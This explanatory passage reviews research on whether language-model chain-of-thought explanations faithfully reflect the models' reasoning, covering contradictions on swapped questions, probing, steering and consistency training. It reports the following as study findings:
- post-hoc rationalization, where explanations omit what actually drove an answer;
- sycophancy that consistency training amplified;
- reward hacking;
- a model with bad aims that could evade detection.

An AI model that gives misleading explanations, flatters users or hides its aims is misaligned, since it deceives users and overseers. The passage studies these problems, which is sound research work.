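If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations helped for every model. They helped much less on moral dilemmas (6.0%) than on diabetes diagnoses (42.8%).

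Any sensible explanation might produce some of this gain, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its reasoning that other models' explanations lack. But the substitutes still produced around nine-tenths of the gain, so a high gain alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

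Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of them left all five observers with the wrong prediction. One cause is that models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so this randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

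One of the misleading explanations involves a swap similar to those in the comparison tests. GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, which again killed the men, although its stated rule required going straight both times. Mayne, Kang and colleagues add in their summary of the study that neither explanation mentioned gender. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but two answers aren't enough to show that the model follows such a rule.

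This measure would add little on an ordinary swapped comparison. An observer who knows that a model answered Yes to "Did *Copper Moon* come out later than *Late Frost*?" can predict a No to the swapped question without reading the explanation. An explanation helps only if the first answer leaves the new question open and the explanation contains enough information to settle it. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with an example from earlier work. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that they weigh two grams and one gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't give the weight of the bill, so a wrong prediction may not be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

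A question about only one of the films would avoid both problems. If one explanation dates *Late Frost* to 1998 and another dates it to 1987, an observer would predict opposite answers from them to "Did *Late Frost* come out before 1990?" At least one of those predictions must be wrong, even if both original answers were right.

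## Does a contradiction show that the explanation misreports the reasoning?

A contradiction can show that an explanation leaves something out. It doesn't show, without further evidence, that the model settled on an answer first and made up the reasons afterwards. The inference runs as follows:

1. A model answers Yes when asked whether *Copper Moon* came out later than *Late Frost*, and Yes again when the films are swapped. It does so over many runs, so a stray answer can't be the cause.
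2. Each explanation, read alone, supports the Yes that goes with it.
3. No single set of dates, combined with a single rule, leads to both answers.
4. At least one answer therefore depended on something that neither explanation mentions, such as a preference for Yes or the order of the names.

The repetition in the first step is essential because a model that doesn't know a date may guess a different one each time, in which case two single responses will often conflict by chance.

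The unmentioned influence could work in two ways. The model may lean towards Yes from the start and then write dates that fit, which is post-hoc rationalization. Or the order of the names may affect which dates the model writes, and the model then answers by comparing them. In the second case the written dates determine the answer, and different dates would have produced a different one. The explanation omits only why the model wrote those dates. The text could be identical in both cases, so reading the responses can't show which one happened.

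### Two senses of faithfulness

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, use a distinction from their earlier work that helps here. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. It has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but may still describe the decision accurately. Applied to the films, the two senses come apart like this:

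| How the model reaches its Yes | Does the answer depend on the written dates? | Do the written dates reflect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| It leans towards Yes and writes dates to fit | No | No |
| It compares two dates internally, then writes them down | No | Yes |
| The order of the names affects which dates it writes, and it compares those | Yes | In part |
| It writes the dates it has learned, whatever the order, and compares those | Yes | Yes |

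Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern they found "implicit post-hoc rationalization", which describes the first row. But their criterion would also flag the third row, and they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causality. They say they measure behavioural faithfulness, which means that a model's explanations across paired questions fit its answers. They treat this as necessary for cognitive faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the internal computation.

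Whether a contradiction shows that an explanation misreports the reasoning depends on how much a faithful explanation has to include. If it only has to give the dates and the rule the model used, two faithful explanations can contradict each other, because the model used different dates each time. If it also has to include whatever made the model come up with those dates, at least one of the two explanations is incomplete. That is a demanding standard, since people can seldom say why a particular date came to mind either.

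### Different facts or a preferred answer?

The third row is the main alternative to rationalization. Different wordings may lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts may then decide the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but give three reasons to doubt that it fully explains the contradictions.

Models sometimes switched arguments while keeping their facts, in a median of 18% of flagged pairs. The median rises to 45% if pairs with changed facts are included. Both figures are rough because they depend on a judge model's labels. Even if the 18% is right, it rules out only differences in recalled facts. The wording of a question could prompt a different argument just as it prompts a different date. For example, something in the wording may have led Gemini 2.5 Flash to write that "south of" has no meaning across continents, and it may then have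 answered No because of what it had written.

Another reason concerns the flagged pairs, a median of 52%, in which the facts changed but the argument didn't. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the facts tend to be correct for one question and wrong for its reverse, and take this as a sign that the model selects facts to suit an answer. But the test flags a pair only if the model does much better on one question than on the other. Facts that change within such a pair will therefore nearly always support the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other, whatever made them change.

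The remaining reason is that the biases are systematic. Arcuschin and colleagues plotted how often Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini answered Yes for each combination of property and comparison word, such as books and "longer than". The models leaned toward Yes for some combinations and toward No for others. For some properties, the lean was similar for both comparison words.

A plain preference for Yes or No would produce a similar lean for both words. A lean that reverses with the word could have a different cause. For example, a model that tends to give the first-named book too few pages will lean towards No on "longer than" and towards Yes on "shorter than", without preferring either answer. The published account doesn't separate these cases further, but the same data could be used to do so.

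Answer biases exist even where recall plays no part. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-4.1 leaned towards Yes on left–right questions although the prompt contained every fact it needed. That makes a similar bias plausible for questions about books and films, but doesn't establish how much of their inconsistency it causes. A more direct test would put both true dates in the prompt. Recall would be the likely cause if the contradictions then disappeared, but couldn't be the cause if they persisted.

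### Signs of an answer before the reasoning

If a model leans towards Yes before it reasons, its internal state might already reflect that. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with linear probes, each trained on the model's state at one layer (from 20 to 80) and one of 11 positions in the prompt. The probes predicted how often the model says Yes to questions with a given property and comparison word. To check that a probe hadn't just memorized the training examples, they left out each of the 29 properties in turn, trained on the other 28 and predicted the Yes rates for the missing one.

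The best probe left 33% of the variance unexplained, so it accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in Yes rates. It read the state at a colon, in layer 44. That is a substantial result, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The 33% is the best of many combinations of layer and position, and all the runs used a single random seed. The best of many attempts usually looks somewhat better than it is.
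- Many of the properties are closely related. With the latitudes of American colleges left out, the probe could still learn from the latitudes of other American places.
- The probe predicts the Yes rate for a kind of question, not the answer to a particular one. In the prompt that the study prints, the only colon comes after the topic and before the question. If the probe used that colon, the model hadn't yet read the names of the two things it would compare.

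The recall account also predicts a result of this kind. If the topic of a question affects which facts a model recalls, information about the topic must be present before the recall happens. A probe could detect that information and predict the resulting bias even if no answer has been fixed yet. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest changing the model's state along the direction a probe has found, as a next step, to see whether the bias changes.

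Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, made this kind of change, known as steering, on different tasks. They used five open models with up to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They recorded each model's state just before its chain of thought began. Then they averaged the states for the questions it went on to answer Yes, did the same for No, and took the difference:

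w = μ_yes − μ_no

The more closely the state for a new question points in the direction of w, the higher its score and the more likely a Yes should be. Cox and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen question with a Yes answer scores higher than one with a No answer, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Every model reached at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The range was 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Chains of thought also generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

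A successful prediction doesn't mean that the chain of thought is idle. If a model can tell at a glance that a sentence is implausible, its state will predict the answer even if the reasoning would have led there independently. The steering experiment is more informative. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the model's state at every token it wrote:

new state = state + αw

This flipped more answers than an equal push in a random direction at right angles to w. The random push also changed many answers, levelling off at around 50%, about what guessing would produce. In one case, a steered model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

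That example fits either account of contradictions, since the steering could have changed the text and the text could have changed the answer. In other cases the answer flipped even though the written premises stayed true, so the text can't have produced those answers. But the steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted directly on that word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether they changed a commitment the model had made earlier. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

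They also edited the chains of thought in cases where the model had answered correctly. Replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with a flawed chain changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms for every model. These models could apparently answer without the chain, but still followed it when it supported a different answer. An answer that is predictable before the reasoning starts can therefore still be affected by what the model writes.

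### Can outputs reveal what happens inside?

A more basic objection is that comparing outputs cannot measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that faithfulness concerns the relation between an explanation and the model's inner workings, while existing tests edit an input and look at how the outputs change. These tests therefore measure the consistency of outputs. A model could produce consistent outputs even if it used separate internal processes to answer and to explain.

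Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. On a logical deduction task, the share of LLaMA-2-7B's explanations rated faithful ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the test. The tests clearly don't all measure the same thing, but some may still track faithfulness better than others. Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed their own measure, which estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. They class it as a measure of consistency too.

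Their paper also offers material for a good reply, in its comparison of a tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours. A consistent story doesn't clear the suspect, because the officer may not yet have asked the question that would expose it. But if two of the suspect's statements conflict, the officer can tell that at least one is false without reading the suspect's mind. Similarly, a rule cited in an explanation implies answers to other questions. If the model's actual answers conflict with those, the rule can't be the whole account of how the model answers.

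The reply works, but a contradiction shows only that the facts were unstable, the rule was unstable or the explanation was incomplete, and more evidence is needed to tell which. A model can contradict itself because it recalls a different date, just as a suspect can because he misremembers. The Ajay River case is stronger than most because Gemini 2.5 Flash placed both the river and the salt flat correctly each time. Unstable facts can't explain that contradiction, so something besides the comparison of latitudes helped decide the answers.

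Like Arcuschin and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank call consistency a necessary condition for faithfulness. But they add that a model could use the same parameters for its answer and its explanation and still contradict itself. This possibility is close to the third row of the table, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that consistency is necessary.

### Is the problem overstated?

Arcuschin and colleagues cite "The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated", a 2024 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. He or she argues that other ways of explaining a model's behaviour have similar problems with faithfulness and give the user less information than a chain of thought does. The probing results partly support this. A probe yields one number, and researchers still have to argue about whether the model uses what the probe detects.

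Later evidence points both ways. Earlier demonstrations of unfaithfulness had mostly planted a hint in the prompt or inserted errors into the reasoning, so it was reasonable to ask whether the problem would occur without them. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions on ordinary questions with neither. But their rates for the best models were well under 1%, and they conclude that most responses are faithful. (Their test can't directly support that conclusion, since an explanation can pass it and still be unfaithful.)

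Mayne and colleagues found that every model's explanations helped observers on average, though some explanations misled every observer. When models predicted people's incomes, the risk of such a misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as high if the two people being compared differed in education, and about 1.25 times as high if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The misleading explanations therefore seem to come mainly from the difficulty of describing how several relevant factors combine, rather than from an attempt to hide a social bias. In the moral dilemmas, however, the risk was slightly higher when the two cases differed in social values.

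Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting a word into a problem and checking whether the explanation mentioned the word when it changed the answer. In one example, describing a building as "greyish" changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer from almost certainly "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but the explanation didn't mention the word. Within each family, larger models did better on this test. Mayne and colleagues saw the same trend for Qwen 3 and, less clearly, for Gemma 3, but not for the commercial models.

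### Labelling a single explanation

All this evidence concerns pairs or large samples. A paired test can't show a reader whether a particular explanation is faithful. At most, it shows that one of the two explanations omits something, without identifying which.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to label individual chains of thought for faithfulness. They collected over 1,000 from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning, so two experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps or evidence that seemed chosen to fit a conclusion. They labelled the chains separately, discussed disagreements and doubtful cases, checked each other's labels, and discarded the cases they couldn't agree on.

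The final agreement between the two was high, with κ between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But the discussions and the discarding were bound to produce high agreement, so it says little about how easy the task was. Nor does it establish that the labels are right. The commonest sign was a skipped step, at 24.4%, yet a chain that skips a step may be an accurate, shortened record of what the model did. The labels break down as follows:

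| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Wrong answers may really come with unfaithful reasoning more often, but the experts may also have looked harder for faults when they could see that an answer was wrong. Shen and colleagues insist on the difference between a mistake and unfaithfulness, and the 189 wrong answers with faithful chains reflect it. A model that reports the wrong date it used is mistaken about the film but describes its own reasoning accurately.

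They then tested 11 automatic methods against the labels, using the F1 score. The best was a judge model that reads the whole chain, adapted from Arcuschin and colleagues. Its scores ranged from 41.6 to 79.2 across the models and subjects, and were much lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash (41.6 to 54.7) than on Llama 3.1 8B (67.8 to 79.2). Shuffling the answer options, which is probably the method closest to changing a question's form, scored between 14.3 and 59.3.

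Calling every chain unfaithful would score about 49 overall, because a third of the labels are "unfaithful", and many of the methods often scored lower. The judge's lead is also hard to interpret, because both the judge and the experts worked from the text alone. They may share an idea of what unfaithful reasoning looks like without either detecting how the model reached its answer.

### When the answers and explanations agree

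Consistency is even weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. In Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison, GPT-2 passed one of the tests every time on two reasoning tasks. That test suggests a wrong answer in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it without mentioning the suggestion. GPT-2 never adopted the wrong answer, mainly because the edits to the prompt had no effect on the model. Its accuracy on these tasks was 53% and 25%, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing.

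Siegel and colleagues note that if a test checks only whether an explanation mentions the word that changed the answer, an explanation that repeats the whole question will always pass. They prefer measures that also penalize an explanation for mentioning words that had no effect on the answer.

Siegel and colleagues found that models imitating explanations written by people scored about as well as models explaining themselves in their own way. They suggest that people and models may rely on the same factors in these problems. If so, a model trained to write what a sensible person would write will often describe its own decision correctly, without any access to how it made that decision. On a problem that the model solves in an unusual way, the same training would produce a convincing but false explanation.

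For comparisons, a sensible explanation nearly always cites the two dates or areas. Suppose a model always gives 2004 for *Copper Moon* and 1998 for *Late Frost*, always applies the same rule, and changes its answer from Yes to No when the question reverses the order of the films. It may have compared the dates. It may equally have judged *Copper Moon* to be later because it associates the lead actor with more recent work, then cited the dates because people usually give dates as reasons. Its answers and explanations would be the same in both cases, in every form of the question.

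## Can contradictions be caught or trained away?

Users can catch contradictions without training the model. Before relying on an answer to "Is X larger than Y?", a user can ask "Is Y larger than X?" in a separate conversation and disregard both answers if they conflict. Pres and colleagues describe a general version of this check, in which a system samples answers to a group of related questions and discards any set of answers that breaks the required relation.

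### Asking both forms

Suppose users ask a model about 1,000 comparisons without ties, and are equally likely to use either form of each question. The model answers both forms correctly for 700 comparisons and both incorrectly for 100. It says Yes to both forms for another 120, and for the last 80 it chooses each answer at random, with Yes and No equally likely.

| What the model does | Comparisons | Asked one form: right / wrong | Asked both forms: right / wrong / withheld |
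|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 700 | 700 / 0 | 700 / 0 / 0 |
| Has the fact backwards | 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Says Yes to both | 120 | 60 / 60 | 0 / 0 / 120 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 / 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 / 200 | 720 / 120 / 160 |

The check cuts the number of wrong answers from 200 to 120 and raises accuracy among the remaining answers from 80% to 85.7%. It catches all of the answer bias and half of the guessing. But every comparison needs a second query, and 160 comparisons get no answer.

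Half of those 160 answers would have been right, and that proportion doesn't depend on the invented numbers. When a model says Yes to both forms, exactly one Yes is right, so on average the check discards as many right answers as wrong ones. It is worth using only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The check misses the 100 comparisons that the model consistently gets backwards, which are most of the remaining errors. It also works only when the two questions have opposite correct answers. If the second question had been "Is Y smaller than X?", the 120 comparisons where the model answered Yes twice would all have passed.

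Majority voting on one form at a time can instead make contradictions more common. The invented model described earlier answers Yes 90% of the time when Yes is right and 60% of the time when No is right, so it contradicts itself on 58% of pairs. If a user keeps the most common of five answers to each question, the Yes rates rise to 99% and 68%, and the model contradicts itself on 68% of pairs. With 101 answers, it contradicts itself on about 98% of pairs, and accuracy falls to about 51%, from 65% without voting. Voting removes random variation around a model's most common answer, but this model's bias toward Yes makes Yes its most common answer even when No is right.

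Pooling the votes from both forms helps. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, the right answer got 198 of 200 votes in one form but only 74 of 200 in the other. A majority vote on the second form alone would be wrong, but the right answer wins the pooled vote by 272 to 128. In general, the right answer's share of the pooled vote equals the model's accuracy on the pair. That share is above one half whenever the model says Yes more often where Yes is right than where No is right, however strongly it leans towards one answer. If the model says Yes more often where No is right, pooling gives the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues' repair methods extend pooling from one pair to a whole ordering.

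### Agreement as a training objective

Language models usually learn from one answer at a time. The training raises the probability of a known good answer, or rewards an answer that scores well, without looking at what the model says to related questions. Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency function, φ, which takes a group of questions together with the model's answers to them. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are related as the questions require and −1 if they aren't. The quantity to maximize is its average over the answers that the model might give:

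E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

For a swapped comparison, φ is −1 when both answers are Yes or both are No, so its average is the negative of the contradiction rate. For three events, φ could cover all six questions at once and also penalize cycles.

This term goes beside an ordinary training objective:

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L rewards accuracy on questions with known answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

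Without L, a model could satisfy φ trivially. A model that always says Yes is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Pres and colleagues worry about excessive caution, and a model that answered "Cannot be determined" to everything would never contradict itself. Swapped comparisons rule out always saying Yes, but they don't rule out a rule such as "whichever name comes first in the alphabet is the larger". That rule gives consistent answers to every swap and even puts all the items in a single order.

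Adding L helps only if λ isn't too large. If L is plain accuracy, the model with 1,000 comparisons scores 0.80 − 0.16λ, because its accuracy is 80% and it contradicts itself on 16% of pairs. The alphabet rule scores about 0.50 whatever λ is, so training would prefer it once λ passed 1.9. (Real objectives use log-probabilities, which would move the threshold but not remove the trade-off.)

Pres and colleagues describe several ways to train for consistency, such as using φ as the reward in reinforcement learning, or sampling groups of answers and training the model on the consistent ones. They argue that it is often easier to state how two answers should be related than to supply the right answers, and that a language model can often judge whether the relation holds. They also conjecture that such training might generalize, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others,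 but theirs is a position paper and reports no training runs.

### How consistency can entrench errors

Training a model only to avoid contradictions can reinforce its errors. The contradiction rate is C = (1 + b² − d²)/2, where b is the model's bias and d is its separation of the two questions. Training can lower C by shrinking b, which is what a trainer wants, or by moving d away from zero in either direction. A model with its facts backwards has d = −1 and C = 0. If a model leans slightly the wrong way on some comparison, the consistency term alone will push it further in that direction.

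A simple training recipe can make this worse. Suppose a trainer picks one form of each comparison at random, takes the model's answer, and teaches the model to give the matching answer to the other form. With the invented model that says Yes 90% and 60% of the time, those answers are right 65% of the time. If the training works perfectly, the results change as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
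|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 58% | 0% |
| Right in both forms | 36% | 65% |
| Wrong in both forms | 6% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |

Joint accuracy has nearly doubled without adding to the model's knowledge, and comparing its answers to the two forms no longer catches any errors. Training only on pairs whose answers already agree would work better, since 86% of those are right (0.36 out of 0.42), as would taking the target from a pooled vote.

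### Training against biased prompts

When the two forms differ by a biasing remark, the trainer has a better idea of which answer to keep. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes two methods that use this. Chua and colleagues (2024) take a model's answer to a clean prompt, then train the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a biasing cue, such as the user's wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of prompt pair but train the model's internal activations on the biased prompt to match those on the clean one. A swapped comparison has no clean prompt to copy from, because neither order of the names is the unbiased one.

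Africa and Mani tested versions of both methods along with five others, including training on the answers a model is most confident in and training on its revisions of its own drafts. They first trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the particular tests it will face;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour more broadly;
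- spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

Then they applied the consistency training and measured each fault again. The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became rarer, and the mean change in percentage points for the two methods based on clean prompts.

| Fault | Runs, all seven methods | Fault became rarer | Mean change: matching answers | Mean change: matching activations |
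|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

(The run counts add up to 682, although the paper gives a total of 602.)

The training usually made sycophancy worse, even with methods designed to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models each team started with. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani began with models that were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts. The quality of the clean answers therefore limits how well this kind of training generalizes.

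The result may not apply to most deployed assistants. In Llama models without assistant training, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average, while in the versions with that training it hardly changed (−0.2 points). Africa and Mani also induced the sycophancy artificially, by training the models to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. They then counted how often the models confirmed incorrect answers.

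They suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and amplifies stable ones. Sycophancy takes much the same form every time, whereas reward hacking varies a great deal. A control supports part of this account. When models were trained on their own most likely answers, with no consistency step, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Some of the improvement on reward hacking may therefore come from self-training in general, but self-training alone does not seem to explain the rise in sycophancy. In comparison questions, a firm lean towards Yes would be a similarly stable fault. Training on paraphrases could strengthen it, because the lean gives the same answer to every paraphrase, but training on swaps would count against it.

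Training can also affect answers to unrelated questions. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models help with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

### Explanations that predict other answers

A trainer can also leave the inconsistency in place and train the model to reveal it in its explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps another model predict the first model's answer to a related question. Mayne and colleagues used the same idea to evaluate explanations rather than to train a model.

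Hase and Potts make the related questions in two ways. In the first, they add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the related question is the same one without the cue. Most of the cues point to a wrong answer. In the second, a language model writes a new question on the same topic, perhaps by asking about different things or by changing "most" to "least". They keep only new questions on which the model being trained and the predicting model, called the simulator, disagree about the right answer, so that the simulator can't succeed just by answering the question itself.

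Each round of training goes through these steps:

1. The model answers both questions, with a chain of thought for the original.
2. The simulator reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the related question.
3. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain, with up to ten attempts to produce one from which the simulator predicts correctly.
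4. Training makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. A chain gets extra weight if it corrected a prediction that the simulator would have got wrong from the answer alone, or spoiled one that it would have got right.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct or whether the model resists the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut, and adds that she thinks the answer is No. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers No both before and after training, but Yes when the user gives no opinion. Before training, its chain of thought doesn't mention the influence of her opinion. After training, it gives reasons for Yes, then states that it will adjust its response to match her perspective. The answers with and without the cue still conflict, but a reader can now see why from the chain of thought.

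Hase and Potts measure success on cues with a score called the G-mean:

G = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A simulator that attributed every answer to the cue would have perfect recall but score zero, because every answer the cue hadn't changed would be a false alarm.

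For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by between 31 and 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, and by 35.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper's summary calls the MMLU gain "35 accuracy points", but the G-mean is not accuracy. The figures for the logic questions also don't seem to fit the stated range. Recall reportedly rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%, which would raise the G-mean from about 34 to at least 92, a gain of about 58 points.

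The improvement is large either way, and it comes from the explanations. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before. The model also named cues that were absent from its training. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets after training on MMLU. Telling a model to explain itself faithfully helped much less than training. With its best prompt, which described the test in detail, Qwen3-235B was still 25 points behind the trained version.

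The training helped much less in several other cases:

- On the questions written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from answers that were easier to predict, not from better explanations. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.
- Some cues argue *against* an answer, for instance by labelling it incorrect. Training on these raised Qwen3-235B's score from 53% to only 57%, although it learned the training examples perfectly. Hase and Potts suggest a link with the trouble that language models have with negation.
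- Training on cues didn't improve explanations for the other kind of question, or the reverse.

Another experiment may explain the small gain on generic questions. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the related question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model guessed which cue to discuss, often wrongly. An explanation can't cover every way a question might change. A swap should be easier to anticipate than most changes, but Hase and Potts don't report separate results for inverted questions.

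### Explanations that use the same evidence

A different approach trains explanations to draw on the same parts of the question as the answer did. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, estimate how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer, and how much it contributed to the explanation that followed. They rank the words by importance in each case and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

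ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of words and δ is the difference between a word's two ranks. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.

For each question, the model writes five explanations of its answer. Direct preference optimization then trains it to favour the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest, much as Zhao and Daumé did with their own score.

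The gains were small in absolute terms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206 on a set of common-sense questions and from 0.120 to 0.149 on easy science questions. On the science questions, the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from −0.019 to 0.018. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding score on the common-sense questions barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Training only on the best explanations, without the worst for contrast, lowered Llama's average to 0.107.

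The improvement carried over to two new datasets, where models trained on one set of questions gained between 9.5% and 14.3% when they both answered and explained. Accuracy changed little on the original datasets. On one of the new ones, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.7%, a difference of only about ten questions.

The gains carried over less well to new ways of measuring importance. One method hides words at random and measures how the model's probabilities change, while another uses the model's gradients. Training with one did little to improve scores under the other. Admoni and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the same sets of five explanations. The same explanation came first in both rankings about 20% of the time, and the top three overlapped by about 60%. Two unrelated rankings of five things would agree this much by chance, though the paper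 describes the agreement as moderate. At least one of the methods must therefore be a poor guide to which explanation best reflects the decision, unless they measure quite different things, as Admoni and colleagues believe.

Even a perfect score would not rule out contradictions. In a question about whether *Copper Moon* came out later than *Late Frost*, the important words are presumably the two titles and "later". Explanations could rely on exactly those words and still give a film a different release date each time the titles are swapped.

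### Do the explanations only look more faithful?

Any of these tests becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on it. If a trainer rewards a model for giving the same dates and the same rule in both forms of every question, the model might learn to write matching dates while still deciding some other way. The contradictions that used to expose the problem would then be gone. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent explanations don't guarantee honesty, and warn that people are easily persuaded by plausible reasons. They recommend relying sparingly on human judgements of consistency.

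Human readers may not notice much difference after training. In Admoni and colleagues' study, three people rated 80 of the explanations for plausibility, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

Counterfactual Simulation Training has a better defence, because the simulator checks the explanation against what the model does without the cue. The instructions for rewriting chains do contain a script, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given, says that the cue changes it, and then gives the cue's answer. But a model that only recited this script would falsely report an influence wherever a cue had no effect. The low rate of these false alarms suggests that the trained model can often detect when a cue will change its answer. This evidence is good for cues but much weaker for influences that the training never varied, such as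 the order of two names.

Pres and colleagues also raise the more speculative concern that strong pressure to behave and describe itself consistently might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including how people train and test it. A model with bad aims could use that picture to avoid detection. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee and might report any bad aims. But it is unclear whether the training would produce accurate descriptions in a model with bad aims.

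### From trained relations to new ones

None of these training studies taught a model to answer reversed comparisons consistently and then tested it on relations left out of that training. Studies of remedies for the reversal curse come fairly close, but they test whether a model can reverse new facts, usually about relations it has already seen in both directions. Hase and Potts include some inverted questions in their training, but they test whether explanations improve, not whether answers are consistent.

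The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a model on swapped questions about "larger than" and "earlier than", then test it on "north of" and "parent of". The test should also include relations such as "married to" and "loves", where swapping the names doesn't necessarily reverse the answer. A model that had learned only to switch Yes and No whenever the names were swapped would do well on "north of" and badly on "married to". The researchers would also need to report accuracy on both forms, not just how often the answers agree, to exclude the alphabet rule and consistent errors.
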